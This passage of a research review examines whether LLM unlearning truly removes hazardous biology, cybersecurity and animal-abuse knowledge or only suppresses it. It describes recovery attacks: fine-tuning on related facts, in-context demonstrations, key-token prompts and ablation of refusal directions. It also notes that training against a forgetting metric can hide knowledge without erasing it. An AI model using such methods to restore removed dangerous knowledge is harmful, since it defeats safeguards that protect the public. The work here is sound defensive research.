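J-Access only weakly predicts how much will be recovered (a correlation of 0.18) among models that had passed the standard test of forgetting, which are the ones a developer would consider releasing. It also fails to predict which facts will return. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.50 and 0.56, while the probability the model gave the answer before fine-tuning scored 0.58. Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a few facts reopens a shared route, and that the fine-tuning itself mostly determines which other facts return. That fits the shared push that Palit and colleagues found in ordinary forgetting.

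### Training a model to pass the test

Song and colleagues tested whether training a model to lower J-Access, a possible indicator of recovery risk, would remove knowledge. They added a penalty on the readout to the unlearning loss and trained three models at each of three penalty strengths. They compared these with models made by gradient difference and RMU that had high or low depth scores.

| Model | J-Access | Depth score | Revival rate after fine-tuning |
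|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |

The penalty lowered J-Access, but more of the knowledge came back after fine-tuning. The depth score hardly changed, so the training seems to have hidden the names from this readout without removing the underlying knowledge. Training can keep a name out of the ten highest-scoring tokens in many ways other than erasing the knowledge. NPO has the same problem at the model's output, a few layers later.

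The effect is modest. J-Access fell by 0.12 and the revival rate rose by about 0.10, while the models' general usefulness also dropped. J-Access may also be a poor guide to revival, because the models in the first and fourth rows have similar J-Access but one revived nearly three times as often as the other. The depth score separates them much better. No usefulness score is available for the deep RMU model, so its revival rate of zero could partly reflect damage to the whole model.

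Song and colleagues measured recovery only by fine-tuning. It is not yet known whether J-Access also predicts recovery from demonstrations, but this would be easy to test because all 398 models are public.

### Losing sight of the key words, or refusing to answer

A shared route could fail at its start if the model no longer picks out the words in a question that lead to the answer. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested for this without reading activations. They removed one token at a time from a question and measured how far the log probability of the model's answer fell. They then compared the key tokens, those with the largest effect, before and after unlearning for six methods and three models.

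On questions about news articles, the unlearned models kept roughly the same key tokens in 69.6 per cent of the cases where they still answered correctly, but in only 35.4 per cent of the cases where they no longer did. For the Harry Potter books, the figures were 49.6 and 28.2 per cent. On WMDP they were 24.3 and 18.0 per cent, so the key tokens usually changed even when the models still answered correctly.

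Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on these words. But the change in answer could also cause the change in focus. They calculate key tokens for whatever answer the model gives, and a model that gives a different answer will rely on different words. Measuring which tokens support the correct answer in both models would remove this problem.

More direct evidence comes from prompts that drew attention to the original key tokens. These prompts brought back 51 per cent of the forgotten answers about news and 31 per cent of those about the books, although they contained no new facts. The figure for WMDP was 54 per cent, but it is less convincing because the researchers tried several combinations of key tokens for each question. Even three independent guesses at a question with four options will include the right one 58 per cent of the time.

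Unlearning might also be a kind of refusal, in which the model identifies the topic and declines to answer. In many chat models, refusals of harmful requests depend largely on one direction in the activations. If unlearning works the same way, removing that direction should bring the knowledge back. A small informal experiment tested this on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but found a usable refusal direction in only one, made with a variant of RMU. Removing it ended the refusals but did not raise the model's score on WMDP biology. Removing a different direction, along which unlearning had shifted the activations on hazardous text, closed about 60 per cent of the gap to the original model's score. That model had therefore kept much of the knowledge, but something other than the mechanism for refusing harmful requests was blocking it. One usable model is too few to settle the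 question for other unlearning methods.

### Models that resist examples but relearn quickly

Fine-tuning often restores knowledge that examples in the prompt don't, as it did in the collapsed Yi-6B model. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the *Who's Harry Potter* model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the series, and its Familiarity score came close to the original model's. In both cases, though, the training text contained some of the material the model was supposed to have lost, so part of the gain could be new learning.

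Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a cleaner test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They divide the forget set into two parts, T and V, that share as little information as possible. After the model unlearns both parts, the experimenter fine-tunes it on T alone and tests it only on V. This test, called retraining on T, follows the same logic as demonstrations about other facts, except that the facts go into the weights instead of the prompt.

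Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B, with 80 per cent of each forget set in T. The "Years" set contains twentieth-century events and their dates. The results for RMU follow, with the share of the gap calculated the same way as for demonstrations.

| Forget set | Original model | After RMU | After fine-tuning on T | Share of gap closed | MMLU after RMU (original 65.1) |
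|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 62% | 45.5 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90% | 52.8 |
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 88% | 56.8 |

The date of one event rarely reveals the date of another, so the fine-tuning can't have taught the model most of what it regained on Years. For biology, a model unlearned with a more resistant method in the same paper scored only 26.4 per cent on V after the same kind of fine-tuning, although its MMLU score was 64.5. The questions in T evidently don't give away the answers in V. But the RMU models had lost 8 to 20 points on MMLU, so part of their recovery may have been repair of more general damage.

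Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation of why the knowledge returns so easily. They measured the main directions along which a model's activations vary on the forget set. A few directions account for most of the variation, because all of the texts share them. Unlearning moved the activations mostly along these dominant directions, and fine-tuning on T often reversed more than 90 per cent of that movement. Under a linear approximation of training, they derive the fraction of the change that fine-tuning reverses along a given direction:

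1 − exp(−c · σ² · n),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along the direction, n is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. Suppose that c · n is 1. A direction with a variance of 4 then recovers 98 per cent of its change, and one with a variance of 0.04 recovers only 4 per cent. If unlearning mostly shifts something that all the forgotten facts share, then training on some of them will bring back the rest. This agrees with the idea of a shared route, although the formula assumes that the fine-tuning text has the same dominant directions as the forget set.

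Demonstrations might be able to push activations back along the same shared directions, but only through layers that unlearning has altered. Fine-tuning can repair those layers. That could be why RMU models recover so well after a little training, even though they often did no better, or even did worse, with examples in the prompt.

### When fine-tuning fails or repairs too much

A model can also fail to relearn because it is broken. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, propose a way to recognise this. For each weight, they square the gradient of the loss on a given text and average the result, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions on that text are to the weight. They then calculate how much the whole pattern of sensitivities changes during unlearning, separately for the forget set, related text that the model should keep, and general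 text.

Researchers applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B to remove the knowledge tested by the WMDP benchmark, then fine-tuned 11 of the resulting models for a fixed time to restore it.

| Effect of unlearning | Methods | Change on the forget set | Change on general text | Accuracy regained, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing changed | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | up to 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
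| Mostly the subject area changed | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| The whole model changed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

The models in the first and last rows look equally resistant to fine-tuning, but for opposite reasons. The first-row models had lost almost no knowledge, so there was almost nothing to regain. In the last row, accuracy on hazardous questions had fallen to chance, and the models had also lost much of their general ability. A researcher who looked only at the final column might conclude that gradient ascent removes knowledge permanently.

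Across the 11 models, larger changes on the forget set were associated with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since methods that changed nothing left nothing to recover. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that the change they measure could come from removal, suppression or a different way of expressing the same knowledge. Researchers can use the measure to judge whether a failure to relearn is worth interpreting, which they can't do from accuracy figures alone.

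Fine-tuning can also raise a score by restoring general abilities that unlearning had damaged. The informal experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct included fine-tuning on school mathematics, which contains no biology. After this fine-tuning, a model unlearned with gradient difference rose from 26 to 54 per cent on WMDP biology, but its MMLU score also rose, from 25 to 55 per cent. Much of the biology gain could therefore come from a recovered general ability to answer questions. The model unlearned with RMU rose from 28 to 70 per cent on biology while its MMLU score fell by three points, which is much better evidence that the hazardous knowledge was still in the weights.

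### What a failed prompt test can prove

A failed prompt test shows that the examples tried did not recover the knowledge from that model. This result is useful to a developer whose users can only write prompts, as long as the test covers the kinds of prompts they are likely to write. It is much weaker evidence about whether the weights still contain the knowledge.

Failure to relearn from demonstrations is weaker evidence that knowledge has been removed than failure to relearn from brief fine-tuning on other facts. Suppose, hypothetically, that removal and suppression are initially equally likely, and that a model that has lost the knowledge never passes either test. If demonstrations restore the knowledge in 40 per cent of suppressed models, a failure lowers the probability of suppression from 50 to 37.5 per cent. If fine-tuning restores it in 90 per cent of them, a failure lowers the probability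 to about 9 per cent. If a model is too damaged to use its prompt or learn from a little training, it would fail both tests whatever its weights contain, and the probability would stay at 50 per cent.

After a failed prompt test, the first step is to check that the model can still use its prompt. If it can, the next step is to fine-tune both the model and a control that was never trained on the forget set on part of that set, then test both on the rest. If the unlearned model relearns faster than the control learns, it must have kept something useful, whether the facts themselves or related knowledge. If it relearns no faster and its general abilities are intact, that is good evidence that the knowledge was removed, though a different kind of fine-tuning might still bring it back.

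## Can removal be made to withstand examples in the prompt?

In Sondej and colleagues' experiment, five solved questions in the prompt restored almost all of the biology score of a model unlearned with NPO, but had almost no effect on a model unlearned with their own method, RepSelect. They argue that older methods change parts of the model's internal representation that hazardous and harmless text share, which makes the changes damaging and easy to undo. RepSelect is designed to leave those parts unchanged.

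### What facts have in common

Sondej and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". In a Llama model with one billion parameters, they computed the weight change that would make this sentence less likely and compared it with the changes for other facts. The change for another country's capital overlapped with it by 84 per cent, but the changes for facts like "water contains hydrogen" overlapped by only 7 to 10 per cent. Training the model to forget this fact therefore mostly suppresses its knowledge of capitals in general. This damages facts the model should keep, and later training on Spain's capital would undo much of the unlearning. German and Spanish translations of the sentence overlapped with the original by about 50 per cent, and Russian and Portuguese ones by much less, so a fact unlearned in English may survive in another language.

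To find the shared part of hazardous biology, they recorded the activations that the forget set produces at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and ranked directions by how much the activations vary along them. Of the 400 directions they analysed, the strongest correspond to common words and broad themes, such as viruses and outbreaks, and the weaker ones to narrow technical details. On average, one of the ten strongest directions accounts for about 13 times as much of the variation in harmless biology text as one of the weakest hundred, so editing a strong direction disturbs more harmless text.

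They also describe the weak directions as specific to the forget set, but their figures support this less well. The ten strongest directions account for a share of the variation that is 4.3 times as large in hazardous text as in harmless text. For the weakest hundred, the ratio is 1.4, so by this measure the strong directions are more distinctive of hazardous biology. It may be more accurate to say that the strong directions encode the subject, while the weak ones distinguish facts within it.

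Fine-tuning on hazardous text also concentrates its changes in the strong directions. In a short fine-tuning run, 34 per cent of the change within the 400 directions fell in the strongest 50, compared with 12.5 per cent if it had been spread evenly. The older unlearning methods put 33 to 41 per cent of their change there, and RepSelect put about 6 per cent. Xiao and colleagues' finding that relearning mostly reverses the dominant directions fits this pattern.

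This evidence concerns fine-tuning, but it suggests why RepSelect might also resist demonstrations. If demonstrations mainly cancel a shift that all the forgotten facts share, and RepSelect avoids that shift, the demonstrations would have little to reverse. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the task vectors of models unlearned with RepSelect and with older methods.

### How RepSelect filters the update

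RepSelect changes the weight matrices in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that store much of a model's factual knowledge. Such a matrix W turns an incoming activation a into an output Wa. For each token t in the forget set, the training program also calculates a list of numbers g_t, which describes how the loss would change if the output changed. The gradient for the whole matrix is the sum

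G = Σ g_t ⊗ a_t,

where g ⊗ a is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of g times the j-th number of a. Over thousands of tokens, the parts that the activations have in common add up, while the parts peculiar to one fact stay small. An unfiltered update therefore acts mainly on the shared content.

A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, splits G into pairs of input and output directions and gives each pair a strength λ. RepSelect takes the k strongest pairs, 512 by default, and weakens each incoming activation along their input directions v_i:

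a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λ_i) ⟨a, v_i⟩ v_i, summed over the k directions.

Here ⟨a, v_i⟩ is the amount of a that lies along v_i, and λ_min is the smallest of the k strengths. The formula multiplies the part of a along each v_i by λ_min/λ_i. This removes nearly all of the part along a very strong direction, but doesn't change the part along the weakest direction or anything outside the k directions.

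For example, suppose there are only two directions. The first is shared by many facts and has strength 10, and the second has strength 1. An activation with 5 units along the first and 2 along the second loses 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 units of the first and none of the second, so a′ has 0.5 units along the first and 2 along the second. The first direction's share of the squared length falls from 86 per cent to 6 per cent.

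RepSelect weakens the output side in the same way. In this example, filtering only the input side would change the strengths in the gradient from 10 and 1 to 1 and 1, while filtering both sides changes them to 0.1 and 1. In general, a strength of λ_i becomes λ_min²/λ_i, so the strongest of the k pairs in the original gradient becomes the weakest of them in the update.

The full procedure first trains a temporary add-on that brings out the unwanted knowledge or behaviour. It then goes through the forget set once, adds up the gradients, filters the total and changes the weights in a single step. The developer can store the filtered update and try it at several strengths without repeating the training. One run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

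Without the filter, the same kind of update could not unlearn the material within the limit on side effects. When Sondej and colleagues confined updates to weaker directions, the models generally unlearned more and fine-tuning could restore less, although on Qwen3.5-9B the stronger directions at first had more effect on the animal abuse material.

They now recommend a variant that takes the directions from harmless text and divides by the squares of the strengths. It approximates the update that most reduces forget-set knowledge for a given disturbance of harmless text. This is a clearer justification than the claim that weak directions belong to the forget set. But all published tests with demonstrations used the earlier version.

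### RepSelect with five and ten demonstrations

The next table shows RepSelect's scores, which are again average probabilities per token of the correct or harmful answer.

| Model and test | No demonstrations | 5 | 10 | Original model with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hazardous biology | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.549 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, hazardous biology | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.222 |
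| Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.148 |

Demonstrations restored almost nothing. The researchers chose each method's settings by its score with five demonstrations, so the comparison between methods is fair, but the scores are probably somewhat optimistic. The results also come from the method's inventors and cover two models and two kinds of material.

The scores are suspiciously low for models that have only lost the information. A model that had never learned the biology would spread its probability over plausible answers and sometimes give a fair amount to the right one. A score of 0.001 suggests that training made the correct answers less likely than they would be in such a model. The same applies to animal abuse, where much of a harmful response consists of ordinary words. Testing a model that was never trained on the material, with the same demonstrations, would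 show how much lower these scores are than those of a model that simply doesn't know the answers.

General damage may also explain part of the resistance, but no MMLU scores are available for the models tuned against demonstrations. RepSelect left MMLU almost unchanged on Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.638 compared with 0.640 for the original, but Sondej and colleagues measured this on models tuned to resist fine-tuning, which had lost much less of the unwanted behaviour. On animal abuse, RepSelect lowered those models' scores only from 0.156 to 0.128 on Llama and from 0.128 to 0.090 on Qwen, while the models tuned against demonstrations scored 0.000 on the same test. In principle, both sets of models had the same limit on side effects. When the researchers loosened that limit thirtyfold in a separate biology test, RepSelect became more resistant to fine-tuning, but its MMLU score fell from about 0.7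 to 0.494.

The models tuned to resist fine-tuning give better evidence of selective unlearning, at least for biology. After fine-tuning on related facts, the answer probability on Llama was 0.038 with RepSelect, 0.148 with NPO and 0.168 with the original model. When the models wrote answers in their own words, the worst-case overlap with the correct answers after fine-tuning was 16.9 per cent for RepSelect and 25.2 per cent for NPO. Before fine-tuning, RepSelect continued harmless biology texts about as well as the original model, with an overlap of 30.8 per cent against 31.3 per cent.

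Resistance to fine-tuning was weaker for animal abuse. Fine-tuning raised the Llama model's score from 0.128 to 0.178, above the original model's 0.156 before any fine-tuning. So a developer can't assume that a method that removes facts well will also remove a tendency. Testing these same models with demonstrations in the prompt would be informative, since researchers have already measured their general abilities and their response to fine-tuning.

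### Keeping the shared directions out of the loss

Xiao and colleagues proposed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which also avoids the strong directions, but at an earlier stage. RepSelect filters the calculated gradient, while MCU removes the average activation and the strongest directions from the activations before calculating the loss, so the loss depends only on what is left.

They tested it on several unlearning methods. The most successful was MLP Breaking, which changes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks on forget-set text until they no longer resemble the originals. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier gradient filter similar to RepSelect's. The table shows accuracy on held-out forgotten questions after fine-tuning on other questions from the same forget set.

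| Forget set | Original model, no unlearning or fine-tuning | MLP Breaking | With MCU | With CIR | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 58.8 | 57.5 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 55.8 | 52.0 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| Dates of events | 68.4 | 51.5 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

MCU alone helped by only one to four points. The gradient filter accounted for most of the improvement, and adding MCU to it gave another three to nine points. With both, MMLU stayed within about a point of the original model's 65.1.

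A control experiment supports the idea that the strong directions matter. On cybersecurity, the model recovered to 31.6 per cent when Xiao and colleagues removed the 32 strongest directions from the loss, and to 37.6 per cent when they removed 32 random ones, about the same as with the gradient filter alone. The evidence for biology is weaker because recovery ranged from 24.2 to 36.7 per cent depending on how many directions they removed. The three-point gain there could easily depend on that number.

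They focused on fine-tuning and left attacks through prompts for future work. MCU might also resist demonstrations, for the same reason as RepSelect, but good results against fine-tuning can't show whether it does.

### Forgetting in layers

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten material. Fine-tuning on part of the material disables that mechanism and brings back the rest. Their method is designed to create several mechanisms instead.

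One method splits the forget set into three parts, A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while being trained to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while being trained to keep C, and finally unlearns all three. To forget A while keeping B, the model needs a mechanism that suppresses only A, and that mechanism should stay in place if someone later restores B.

The next table shows Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy on one part after fine-tuning on another. Each cell gives ordinary RMU first and layered RMU second.

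| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Fine-tuning on questions | Fine-tuning on plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 41 → 31 | 48 → 44 |
| C | A | 43 → 26 | 50 → 36 |
| C | B | 39 → 34 | 44 → 42 |
| A | B | 41 → 40 | 45 → 49 |
| A | C | 45 → 50 | 49 → 54 |
| B | C | 46 → 50 | 48 → 54 |

Layering protects material that the model forgot early from fine-tuning on material it forgot later. When the fine-tuning uses material forgotten early, layering gives little protection to material forgotten later, or makes it easier to recover. Averaged over the six cases, layering lowers accuracy by 4 points when the fine-tuning uses questions, but by less than one point when it uses plain text. An attacker who has material from part A therefore gains a good deal.

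A small artificial classifier showed the same one-way pattern. After ordinary unlearning, relearning B brought accuracy on A back to 93 per cent. With layering, accuracy on A recovered to only 30 per cent, but relearning A still restored B almost completely.

Qian and colleagues also tested recovery by fine-tuning, so their results don't show how layered models respond to examples in the prompt. If their explanation is right, the method leaves the knowledge in place and adds more mechanisms that suppress it, and demonstrations from A might be enough to get around all of them. The method also needs careful tuning at every stage, and the model has to distinguish each added part from all the others.

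### Training a fresh model on the unlearned one's outputs

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) applies it after unlearning, training a freshly initialised model on the unlearned model's outputs. The new model starts with none of the original's knowledge and learns only from those outputs, so it can't acquire information that remains in the unlearned model's middle layers but never affects its outputs.

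Distillation is attractive when unlearning has only suppressed a fact, because the student may not inherit the hidden copy. Its success still depends on the student's training texts. If traces of the forgotten subject appear in the teacher's outputs on some of those texts, even as slightly raised probabilities, the student could learn them.

Sondej and colleagues describe the approach as effective but say it takes about as much compute as training a model from scratch. They didn't test it, so there is no comparison with RepSelect under the same demonstrations. In theory, a distilled student should respond to demonstrations much like a never-trained control. It could still learn a simple rule from its prompt, but it would have no stored facts for the examples to bring back.

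### Resistance that comes from damage

When Diamant and colleagues tested unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, RMU, SimNPO and OrthoGrad all stayed at chance with ordinary demonstrations. RMU held out best of all the methods against the strongest adversarial prompts, but it also removed a lot of harmless knowledge.

They measured that loss with WMDP++, their extension of the WMDP benchmark, which includes 100 safe questions on neighbouring topics for each subject. GPT-5.2 sorted each subject's hazardous questions into 25 categories and wrote four safe questions for each category. They told it to match the technical depth of the originals but keep to topics such as mechanisms, structure, evolutionary history and diagnosis.

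A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions for relevance, correctness and safety. Only language models checked the biology questions, because a proper review would have taken highly specialised experts a lot of time. One of those models, GPT-5.2, had also written the questions, so the biology set may still contain errors that it missed when checking its own work. The biology answer options may also contain clues to the correct answers, which could explain why a small model got every question right.

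The table gives each model's scores on hazardous questions, safe neighbouring questions and MMLU. The hazardous score is the highest that any of three adversarial attacks produced, except for the original models, where it is the score without an attack.

| Model and subject | Version | Hazardous questions, strongest attack | Safe neighbouring questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, biology | Original | 69.1 | 100 | 60.1 |
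| Llama-3-8B, biology | RMU | 28.1 | 26 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | ELM | 49.1 | 48 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | SimNPO | 60.1 | 29 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity | Original | 44.4 | 97 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity | RMU | 26.6 | 25 | 23.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, biology | Original | 65.9 | 98 | 58.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, biology | RMU | 36.4 | 47 | 57.6 |

After RMU, Llama does no better than guessing on the safe biology questions. A set of 100 questions is too small to measure small losses reliably, but a fall of 74 points is far too large to be chance. Flaws in the test don't explain the fall either, because the original model could answer the questions and the unlearned one couldn't.

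The cybersecurity version is an even clearer example of damage. It resisted every attack, but it scored below chance on MMLU, so it had lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on almost any subject. No prompt could have revealed hazardous knowledge on this test, even if the weights still contained it.

Unlearning that damages neighbouring knowledge doesn't always resist attack. SimNPO harmed Llama's safe biology answers nearly as much as RMU did, yet the strongest attack restored most of the SimNPO model's hazardous score. RMU therefore blocked access to the hazardous knowledge more thoroughly, but it didn't selectively remove it. RMU also blocked the neighbouring knowledge, and Doshi and Stickland restored hazardous biology to another RMU version of Llama by fine-tuning it on ordinary web text. A broad obstruction that training can lift but prompts can't would explain all of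 these results.

RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by one point but lowered its score on the safe neighbouring biology questions by 51. A developer who checked only MMLU could easily miss this damage, because MMLU covers dozens of subjects and a severe loss in a small area hardly changes the total. The MMLU scores for RepSelect and MCU have the same limitation. RepSelect's good continuations of harmless biology text are more reassuring, but writing the next few words of a web page is easier than answering a technical question.

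The safe questions would be a useful test of the RepSelect models that resisted demonstrations. If these models answered the safe questions normally and could still use their prompts, while the hazardous answers stayed unavailable, general damage would be unlikely to explain their resistance.

### Knowledge that the user supplies

Even perfect removal can't stop a capable model from using information in its prompt. *UnUnlearning* argues this, and O'Brien and colleagues observed it in models trained on filtered data. Changing the weights can prevent it only by making the model worse at reading or reasoning about the subject, as happened to the standard RMU models. That also makes the model less useful for harmless work.

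To stop such use, a developer has to inspect both the model's input and its output. An input filter can look for hazardous documents or solved questions on a forbidden subject. But it would probably let school biology questions through, and these restored most of the score on hazardous questions that the ELM version of Zephyr had lost. Catching that kind of recovery requires checking the output.

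An output filter can judge an answer without knowing whether the model recovered it from its weights, copied it from the prompt or worked it out, because a dangerous instruction could do the same harm in each case. But the filter may also need to read the prompt, since an answer such as "B" means nothing without the question. Filters also make mistakes, as ECO's classifier did when one prompt asked about both a forgotten author and a retained one.

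These filters protect a model only while the developer controls the service that runs it. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters and can also fine-tune it, so openly released models need more than resistance to demonstrations. On a hosted service, removal and filtering can support each other, because removal forces a user who lacks the knowledge to find it elsewhere and put it in the prompt, where an input filter might detect it.
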